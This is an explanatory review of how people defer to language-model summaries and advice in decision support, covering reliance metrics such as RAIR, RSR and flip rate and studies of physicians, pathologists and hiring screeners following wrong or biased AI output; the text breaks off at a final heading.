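# Human authority over language-model interpretations in decision support

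## What does it mean for a person to decide, and how is that measured?

Decision support is software that supplies information, interpretation or advice to a person who formally makes the decision. Pilots, plant operators and doctors used automated alarms and diagnostic aids decades ago, before modern AI. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have widened its use because they can take in many documents and write a fluent account of what the documents mean. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on language models in human decision-making, excluding systems that bypass people, and sorted the arrangements into 17 recurring patterns. Organisations often say that the software informs and a person decides. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand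 work to an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps) "still make the decisions that matter".

An ordinary case shows how much that line can cover. A manager at an insurance company has to rule on a disputed water-damage claim. The file is sixty pages long and includes reports by two surveyors. A language model summarizes it in one page. The manager reads the summary, glances at one of the reports, and signs a letter refusing the claim.

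Suppose the page contains the sentence "the damage is consistent with slow seepage over several years". That sentence is an interpretation, which is output that assigns a meaning to evidence (a summary, a reading, a choice of method) without necessarily naming an action. If the page ended with "refuse the claim", it would also contain a recommendation, which names the option the person should choose. The decision is the commitment that binds the company, and only the manager can make it, by signing. An organisation can ban recommendations and still allow interpretations. Even then, a manager who accepts the sentence about seepage has very little left to decide if the policy covers burst pipes but excludes seepage.

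The manager signed the refusal letter, but her signature doesn't show whether the refusal came from her judgment. To settle that, we would need to know whether she would have refused without the summary, and whether a summary with a different interpretation would have led to a different letter. Each measure below tries to estimate one of these two unknowns. Legal definitions of a decision are a separate matter.

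### What people expect of orientation framing

Orientation framing presents AI output as background for a human decision. It can be a label on the screen ("for information only"), a disclaimer, a staff policy or a company's choice to call its model an assistant. Its defenders expect responsibility to stay clear because one named person is accountable for the outcome. They also expect people to treat the output as provisional, checking it and overruling it if necessary.

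Both expectations appear in the interviews that Vishwarupe, Shadbolt, Flechais and a fourth colleague conducted for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026). They spoke to 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies and held follow-up interviews with 15 of them. The interviewers did not bring up the words "tool" and "teammate"; the distinction emerged from the answers. A model counted as a tool when it offered suggestions or drafts and a human reviewed them. "If it's suggesting things and I'm still deciding, that feels fine," said one software engineer. Under this framing, errors count as limits or misuse of the tool, so someone is clearly responsible for them. People became uneasy once a model contributed to the reasoning itself, because they struggled to say who owned the result. Some teams responded by narrowing the model's task or adding review steps, and others dropped the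 integration even though they could see it might improve performance.

The interviews are good evidence of what organisations find defensible but weak evidence of behaviour, because they record how designers reasoned about systems and nobody watched the eventual users at work. The interviewees' hesitation began where a model was expected to contribute to reasoning, interpretation or decisions, and the insurer's one-page summary does that even if it is called a tool. The choice of role can also change the model's output as well as its label, as Chappidi and colleagues found when they tried different roles on real clinical cases.

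Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, grounds the defence of human authority in hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. On this account, a language model produces candidate readings, which are statistical continuations of a prompt and guide action only after a person takes them up. Full understanding belongs to people who are situated in a history and a discipline and can answer for their conclusions. A model's reading of a statute or a claims file is therefore a fallible suggestion, however well written, and the human reader remains responsible for settling on a meaning.

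Razeghi does not assume that people will behave accordingly. He predicts "overreliance drift", in which users who repeatedly see fluent output check it less and less until their oversight is nominal. He also predicts "authority laundering", in which an organisation cites the output as neutral expert judgment and ignores the value choices in it, including those it made when configuring the system. As a remedy, Razeghi proposes a procedure for high-impact or hard-to-reverse commitments. People and system first set out several plausible readings and write down the assumptions behind each. They then link the readings to evidence, compare them, choose one while keeping the disagreement on record, and log who authorised the choice.

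In the insurer's case, that would mean a page showing "slow seepage" beside "burst pipe", with references to the file for both and a note of why the manager preferred one. It would also use up some of the time the summary saved. Razeghi's argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and establishes at most that people ought to treat outputs as proposals and that organisations ought to make this possible.

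### The right to decide and control over the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it, and top executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. The paper is about people in hierarchies, but its mechanism, a difference in information, also applies to software.

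In the model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) consider a set of possible projects. With probability *E* the principal learns what the projects are worth, and a higher *E* costs her more time and effort. The agent learns the same with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed one cannot tell a good project from a harmful one, so she accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. Her expected payoff is

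*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. The middle term is the rubber stamp. Throughout it the principal keeps full formal authority and could overrule the agent at any moment. The agent has the real authority.

The manager corresponds to the principal and the summary to the agent. If she studies the whole file in one case out of five, and a usable summary is always available, the summary determines the decision in the other four. When *α* is high, accepting the proposal is the best thing an uninformed person can do, so this need not be laziness. But a small increase in *E* gains her *B*(1 − *eα*) per unit, before subtracting the effort of reading, so she benefits less from reading the file as the advice improves. If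 the advice is nearly perfect, she has almost no reason to read the file, and without reading it she can't notice the few cases in which the advice is wrong.

Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that move real authority downwards without changing the organisation chart, including overload and urgent decisions. An office that buys summarising software because its staff have too many files is already overloaded.

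The comparison has limits. A human subordinate has private interests, and one of the main benefits that Aghion and Tirole find in delegation is that more authority makes him work harder to find good projects. This benefit doesn't apply to a language model. For software, *α* is better read as how close the output is to what the manager would have wanted had she known the whole file. The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model knows her *α*, but the manager usually doesn't, and she can find out only by doing some of the reading that the summary was supposed to spare her.

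### Automation bias and the kinds of reliance

Psychologists observed people with full formal authority deferring to machines well before language models existed. In 1990s research on flight crews and automated cockpit aids, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking and judging for oneself. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output (a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning), and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because no alert came. Razeghi applies both to the reading of texts. Omission is more troublesome with summaries, because if the insurer's page leaves out the second surveyor, who blamed a burst pipe, the manager has no false statement to catch.

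Research on control rooms added the reverse error, which is rejecting automation that would help. In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray had people operate a simulated pasteurisation plant and studied when they chose manual or automatic control. The choice depended on how much operators trusted the automation compared with their own skill, so a confident operator might switch off useful automation. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology called the two errors misuse and disuse. Today's terms are over-reliance, which means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

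Reliance is a behavior, and trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank client who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot establish whether people rely on a system, let alone whether they rely on it appropriately.

A weakness of the usual definition of appropriate reliance is that it judges decisions in hindsight. If an adviser is right nineteen times in twenty and nobody could have detected its errors, always following it is a sensible policy, yet the definition says a manager who does so over-relies in the twentieth case. Guo et al. (2024) object that the definition is binary, and they distinguish three causes of apparently inappropriate reliance that it treats as one. A person may misjudge how often the AI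 is right. She may judge that correctly but apply a poor rule for when to follow it. Or the researcher may have assumed different stakes from the ones she had in mind, which is a fault in the experiment. Showing people the system's track record might help with the first problem but would do little for the other two.

### Measuring reliance when there is a right answer

Most measures grew out of the judge-advisor design, which psychologists first used to study advice between humans. A participant gives an answer alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. For numerical estimates the standard measure is the weight of advice:

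Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the manager first values the damage at £20,000, the AI estimates £30,000 and she settles on £26,000, she has moved £6,000 across a £10,000 gap, so the weight is 0.6. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it fully. The weight is negative when a person moves away from the advice and above one when she overshoots it. It is undefined when her first estimate matches the advice. The formula doesn't include the true value of the damage, so it can't show whether 0.6 is too much or too little. The best weight is 0.5 when both estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, and it should be higher when the adviser is better.

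For choices between options, the simplest measures count matches. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for two common ones. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction takes only the cases of initial disagreement and gives the share in which the person switched to the system's answer. Neither distinguishes good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a pair of ratios that do:

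Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person adopted the advice / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person kept her answer / all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

They leave out every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

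Suppose the manager rules on 100 claims, each with one correct answer, pay or refuse. Working alone, she gets 70 right. The AI is wrong on 10 of those 70, and she keeps her own answer in 6 of those 10. Of the 30 claims she first got wrong, the AI is right on 20, and she adopts its answer in 13. Her RAIR is 13/20, or 65%, and her RSR is 6/10, or 60%. She has lost 4 correct answers and gained 13, so her accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. The AI alone would have scored 80%, from the 60 claims both got right and the 20 only the AI got right.

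Three other invented people can start from the same first answers, receive the same advice, and treat disagreement differently:

| Response when the AI disagrees | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Final agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, weighing each case | 65% | 60% | 79% | 87% |
| Always adopts the advice | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Never adopts the advice | 0% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
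| Tosses a coin (on average) | 50% | 50% | 75% | 85% |

The person who exercises no judgment after seeing the advice gets the best score. The coin-tosser gains five points because the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so switching at random helps more often than it hurts. The manager's nine-point gain is real, and it is worth having if claimants get fairer rulings, but it does not show independent judgment. She adopted correct advice 65% of the time and wrong advice only 40% of the time, which is better evidence of judgment. The difference between those two rates (RAIR plus RSR, minus 100%) is 25 points for her and zero for the other three.

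The agreement rate misleads in the other direction, by overstating how much the manager defers to the AI. She ends up agreeing with it in 87 cases out of 100, but in 70 of those they already agreed before she saw any advice (both were right in 60 and wrong in 10). Two competent people who never speak to each other will also agree most of the time. The agreement rate also barely distinguishes the manager from the coin-tosser.

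Her 21 remaining errors also arose in different ways. In 4 cases she gave up a correct answer because of bad advice, in 7 she rejected good advice, and in 10 she and the AI were both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues think the distinction matters ethically, since an adviser that leads a competent person into a mistake has done more than share it.

Researchers count these cases differently, so two papers with the same over-reliance rate may have measured different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three systems in use. The traditional one counts any wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong, whatever the person thought at first. By that count, the manager over-relied in 14 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, or 70%. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definitions, the figure is 4 out of 10, or 40%. A third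 system, designed to capture the AI's dominance over its users, sorts cases by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed, so dropping a wrong answer for correct advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance". Final accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, while 10 reported RAIR.

Schemmer and colleagues also call reliance appropriate overall only if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. At 79, the manager falls two points short of the 81 she would need to beat the AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites research across many experiments in which people with AI beat people alone on average but often fell short of the better of the two working separately, as the manager did. This high standard may be the wrong one for an employer who mainly wants fewer mistakes than before.

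Peh and colleagues study tests for job candidates who may use an AI during the test, and they measure how much a good score reflects the candidate. They define the AI floor, *c*, as the success rate of the best low-effort strategy, such as handing in the AI's own output. If a candidate succeeds with probability *P*, the floor scales the information the task gives about her by 1 − *c*/*P*. With a floor of 80% and a success rate of 90%, the factor is about 0.11, so the result gives about a ninth of the information it would give if copying never worked. As models improve, the floor rises and good results become weaker evidence of skill.

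Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why RAIR and RSR have to be read together. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. The verdict was wrong on half of the 16 reviews, by design. Among participants who saw the verdict without an explanation, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. Yet these participants gave up correct answers for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, nearly the same rate at which they gave up wrong answers for correct advice, so the high RSR looks more like a general reluctance to switch. In the group that also saw which words had driven the verdict, the two rates were about 30.6% for wrong advice and 38.9% for correct advice, a wider but still modest gap.

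### Measuring influence when there is no right answer

All of these ratios require a known correct answer, which the insurer's claim may not have. Two experienced adjusters could read the same surveyors' reports, disagree about the cause of the damage, and both defend their conclusions. Over-reliance is then undefined, because there is no wrong advice to follow. A researcher can still ask whether the AI's lean, the option it favours where more than one is defensible, changed the person's choice.

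Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, measured this in a randomised trial of professional analysts. They took decisions with two defensible options, A and B, and let a coin determine which one the participant's AI agent would lean towards. The flip rate is

P(person chooses A when the AI leans A) − P(person chooses A when the AI leans B)

In another invented case, 80% of managers pay a borderline claim when the AI leans towards payment and 50% pay when it leans towards refusal, so the flip rate is 30 percentage points. If 80% paid under either lean, the flip rate would be zero, even though four in five managers in the first group "agreed with the AI". Random assignment removes the ambiguity in the agreement fraction because the two groups differ only in the lean, so whatever people would have preferred anyway cancels out. When each lean is equally likely, the share of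 choices that go with the lean is 50% plus half the flip rate. That share is 65% when the flip rate is 30 points, and 50% when the AI has no influence.

The flip rate comes closest to a direct measure of real authority, since it estimates how often a different output would have produced a different decision. However, it counts a manager who was convinced after weighing a strong argument the same as one who just clicked "accept". Because each person sees an output favouring only one option per decision, the rate describes a group and cannot identify the individuals whose choice would have changed. It can also understate how many people the output affected, because a few contrarians who move against whatever the AI favours offset others who follow it. Nor does the rate measure the quality of decisions. Both options were defensible to begin with, so a high rate may involve no harm in any single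 case and still mean that one system's tendencies are determining the outcome of thousands of cases.

### Summaries and conversations

These designs are even harder to apply to language models, as the manager's file shows. She opened the summary before anything else and never gave a first answer, so nobody can calculate her RAIR or RSR. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed collected a person's own answer before showing the advice. The ratios require that answer, but asking for it changes the behavior being studied, because it is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before accepting advice. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate how much people think for themselves in an office where they see the summary first. The review also found that 20 studies used novices or crowd workers rather than practitioners, and 7 used simulated AI advice.

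Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation with a language model often has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects anything. The manager might ask three follow-up questions, accept the model's chronology, doubt its account of the cause, and borrow its phrasing for her letter. Recording only whether she relied on the model would lose most of that. They suggest tracking influence turn by turn and comparing a user's draft with the final text, sentence by sentence. For open-ended tasks, they would define over-reliance as relying on the model and failing to get the desired outcome. This definition brings back the hindsight problem in a stronger form, since bad luck would count as over-reliance. Someone would also have to decide whose desired outcome matters, and an insurer and a claimant would answer differently.

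Records of checking are easier to collect. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking whether users click through to sources, because heavy reliance with little verification can be a sign of over-reliance even when the usual scores look good. At the insurance company, such a log would show that the manager opened one surveyor's report but not the other. That would be direct evidence about *E*, the chance that she knew what was in the file when she signed, though it would not establish that her refusal was wrong.

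## How often do people follow a language model when it is wrong?

In studies where researchers know the right answer, published rates of people following wrong advice range from below 10% to about 80%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and where the wrong advice came from. Some studies tested a language model's own mistakes. Others altered a model's output or instructed it to give wrong answers, and still others used image-recognition software or advice that no AI had produced.

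### Planted errors

A randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw a set in which the researchers had deliberately introduced errors for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

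*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for physicians given unaltered recommendations and 73.3% for those given flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second did so in 76.1%. Participants could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

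The averages understate the difference on the cases with wrong advice, because the second group also received three good recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. No group worked without AI advice, so the trial cannot show how much of that difference came from the harm wrong advice did and how much from losing the help that right advice would have given.

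In the first experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people in a university laboratory solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Of them, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short justification either way. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong, about 14 points below people working alone.

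Participants opened the chat on only about half the puzzles. When they opened it and got wrong advice, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway (those working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong). The 14-point drop is better evidence of influence because it compares randomly assigned groups. If the chatbot affected answers only when participants opened it, the drop on those puzzles was about 27 points.

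### A model's own errors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians used a model's actual answers, with no planted errors. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives an answer with the passages it relied on. Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic can run on its own computers, generated the answers, including the wrong ones. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and either kept or changed their original answer.

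Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group took a second look without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice.

RAIR, the share of useful corrections that people accept, was 64.3%. RSR, the share of right answers they keep when the advice is wrong, was 64.6%, so the physicians gave up a right answer in 35.4% of the cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. They accepted useful corrections about 29 percentage points more often than wrong advice, so they exercised some judgment. That gap was less than two points among the people in Schemmer and colleagues' study who judged hotel reviews with only the AI's verdict to help them.

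The results looked very different once Chanda and colleagues split them by whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer:

| | A passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice (RAIR) | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

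When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They were more willing to switch answers overall, and the gap between how often they accepted correct advice and how often they gave in to wrong advice shrank from 26 percentage points to 12.

Even so, trusting the citations was a reasonable policy. When either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 84% of cases where a passage seemed supportive and 67% of cases where none did. A physician who switched to CORA's answer whenever the sources looked good would usually have gained by it. But she was probably using the citation to check the answer, and that check failed when CORA was wrong and a passage still seemed supportive. Chanda and colleagues give the example of a passage about the right disease or drug that lacks the specific evidence needed to settle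 the question.

The two RSR figures rest on 23 and 25 decisions, so they are imprecise. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have judged the passages generously. In that case, the citations influenced them less than the table suggests. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the quality of the citations separately from the correctness of the answer.

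### Why 7% and 35% can describe similar behaviour

A much lower figure, 7%, comes from a pathology study of a conventional image detector, which counts cells and writes no text. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation in a sample with too little tumour. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with the detector's predictions on screen. The errors were also real, because the detector itself was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the others.

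The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one common type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right without assistance gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong prediction.

This 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the detector was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The dermatology figure of 35% is a share only of the cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Out of all 736 decisions in the dermatology study, physicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 17, or 2.3%, which is the figure to compare with the 7%. So the two studies provide no evidence that pathologists resist bad advice better than dermatologists do. The share of all decisions is useful for estimating how many diagnoses will go wrong, and the narrower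 share for judging whether the doctor works as a safeguard when the software fails.

The experts made only 29 corrections after right predictions, fewer than the 38 reversals. Yet their estimates moved closer to the truth on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. Both can be true because a verdict changes only when an estimate crosses the 25% line, however large or small the shift. Rosbach and colleagues describe the experts as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted them, whether or not the suggestions were right. But the experts' final estimates gave the detector nearly as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 against 0.55). Some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since people often give somewhat different numbers when they look at the same image two weeks apart, and nobody estimated twice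 without AI for comparison.

### A bias that no single choice reveals

Hiring raises a different problem, because recommendations can be harmless individually but wrong as a pattern. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst, in 1,526 rounds. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally strong CVs. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

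The researchers in this experiment simulated the recommendations instead of using a language model, so that they could set the bias exactly. For moderate bias, they used rates they had measured when real models ranked CVs. For example, 83.5% of recommendations favoured White candidates over Black candidates for high-status jobs. Under severe bias, every recommendation favoured one group.

In a study reported by the University of Washington, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they received no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants' choices shifted towards the favoured group, including when this went against common stereotypes. They followed severely biased recommendations around 90% of the time.

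This 90% is not comparable with the dermatologists' 35%, because four of the five candidates were equally good and participants made no error by choosing whichever of them the software favoured. People might deviate more when they can see differences between applicants. The participants were also paid online volunteers making imaginary hires. But closely matched candidates are probably common in real shortlists, and if the same software favours one group each time, another group loses interviews without anyone making an identifiable mistake. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review, but in her experiment human review removed only a small part of a severe bias.

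### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Experiments that require an answer cannot show whether participants would have preferred not to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline. Across five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers, and it was wrong almost every time. Participants in the first experiment could query the live model, while those in later experiments saw its recorded answers.

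In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments added money for some participants, who earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining:

| Experiment | Incentive | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
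|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment rule shown once | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | ±10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, rule shown at every question | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | ±10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | ±10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the one experiment that asked about confidence, participants who were offered no incentives rated theirs at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People with AI gave fewer right answers overall, so some must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

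Relying on the chatbot may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been, because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had little way of knowing how bad the advice was, and someone who has found that chatbots answer film questions well has a decent reason to believe this one. The researchers also found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on every question except the hardest. The experiments establish that people say "I don't know" less often when they are given an answer. As the researchers acknowledge, they did not test whether the effect would be as large if the advice were usually right, and in that case the change might be an improvement.

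Money made people more careful. Among people with AI, correct answers rose by five to seven points in each experiment. When they could choose whether to ask the AI, they asked less often (with the payment rule kept on screen, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3). They also declined to answer somewhat more often in two of the three experiments, though far less often than people without AI. Most people with AI still lost money by answering. The shares in the table imply that, with the payment rule on screen, they lost an average of about six cents a question, compared with half a cent for people without AI. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. These sums are small, but the base fee for taking part was only 30 pence.

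In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people worked on the puzzles, and some received both payment for accuracy and immediate feedback on every answer. Those who did became far more likely to override wrong advice, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), although wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Because the same people received both, the experiment can't separate the effect of payment from the effect of feedback. Feedback may well be more useful, because it shows people when the AI is failing, but it is also harder to provide outside a laboratory. For example, the insurance manager discussed earlier may never learn whether the damage was slow seepage.

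### Expertise, training and time pressure

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the suggestions. They made the first ten right, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

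Among the pathologists, the effect of experience was smaller. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the detector) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. In the hiring experiment, previous experience of hiring or of AI made no detectable difference. The CVs were equally strong, so an experienced recruiter had nothing extra to notice. Expertise helps people reject wrong advice when it lets them see the error. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people become more likely to defer as an output gets harder to verify independently.

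The evidence for training is weaker. Flawed recommendations still misled the Pakistani physicians after their 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the course helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), medical students heard an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through cases with a chatbot. The weakest students gained most from the AI, but the students did not reliably distinguish when it helped them from when it harmed them. A later trial with 72 physicians who had received AI training tested a behavioural nudge instead of more teaching.

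In the hiring experiment, some participants first took a brief implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Taking the test beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job by up to 13%. Wilson and colleagues also found that people's opinion of the recommendations affected their choices, but that under some conditions the recommendations could sway even people who thought them poor or unimportant.

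Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that overloaded people will leave more of the real decision to whoever informs them, but the experiments only partly support this. Half of the pathologists' estimates were made under time pressure, with a ten-second countdown. The countdown raised their reliance on the detector from 0.48 to 0.54, but they abandoned right answers for wrong ones no more often, 19 times in 280 with the countdown and 19 without. The wrong estimates they switched to were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

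In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, when people opened the chat, they followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time with a 30-second limit on each puzzle and 74.6% of the time without one. Overall accuracy fell from 51.9% without the limit to 38.9% with it, but there was no reliable sign that people deferred more. A countdown is also a poor model of time pressure at work, where a pathologist with a long queue of cases chooses where to save time and may do so by not checking the software.

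### Ignoring advice that is right

If the aim is simply to get more answers right, physicians in the dermatology study relied on CORA too little. CORA was correct in about 87.5% of the decisions, so they would have scored roughly five points higher by copying it every time. In 61 cases, physicians who were wrong on their own still gave a wrong final answer after CORA gave the right one. They abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 cases, so they lost more than three times as many correct answers through under-reliance as through over-reliance.

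An earlier trial supports this. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use ChatGPT with physicians who had only conventional resources in late 2023. The model alone reached a median score of 92% per case, according to the Lifespan Research Institute, but physicians who could consult it did little better than those who couldn't. Rejecting good advice doesn't explain all of the gap between the model and the physicians who used it, because physicians can also fail to ask a chatbot the right question. But a hospital that checked only for excessive trust would have missed most of the problem.

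The count of 61 against 17 doesn't show that copying the model is the best policy for every hospital, because it weighs all mistakes equally and some harm patients far more than others. It also comes from exam-style questions that have one keyed answer and include all the information needed to reach it. A physician examining a patient may have information that the model lacks.

### From planted errors to errors in use

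An experimenter who wants to study wrong advice has to supply enough of it. The flawed group in Pakistan got errors in half its cases, the radiologists in 30% of theirs after the opening run, and the film-quiz participants nearly every time. None of these proportions estimates how often the software is wrong in practice. The harm per decision depends on two things:

Right answers lost per decision = share of decisions where the person is right and the AI wrong × (1 − RSR)

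For the dermatologists, the first term was 48 out of 736, or 6.5%, and the second was 35.4%. Their product is the 2.3% above. If half of CORA's answers had been wrong, and the physicians had been right on their own as often as before and had given way to wrong advice at the same rate, the loss would have been about 12.5%, more than five times as high.

Better models are wrong less often. On the benchmark from which Chanda and colleagues drew their questions, CORA answered 93.0% correctly with GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout. It is harder to predict whether people will follow the remaining errors more or less often. People who keep catching mistakes become wary, so an experiment full of planted errors could understate how readily people accept the rare error of a good system. Razeghi predicts that human oversight will become nominal in this way, and an experiment lasting under an hour would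 not detect the change. On the other hand, a practising doctor might be more careful than study participants, who have no patient to answer to and often no colleague to ask.

There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists saw patients after a language-model chatbot had prepared the consultation. The researchers compared these specialists' clinical notes with notes from consultations without the chatbot. A classification analysis barely distinguished the two sets, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the model's content. It is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about occasional errors, because such a comparison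 could easily miss a change in two decisions out of a hundred, roughly the effect of wrong advice in the dermatology study.

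## Who decides when the evidence supports more than one answer?

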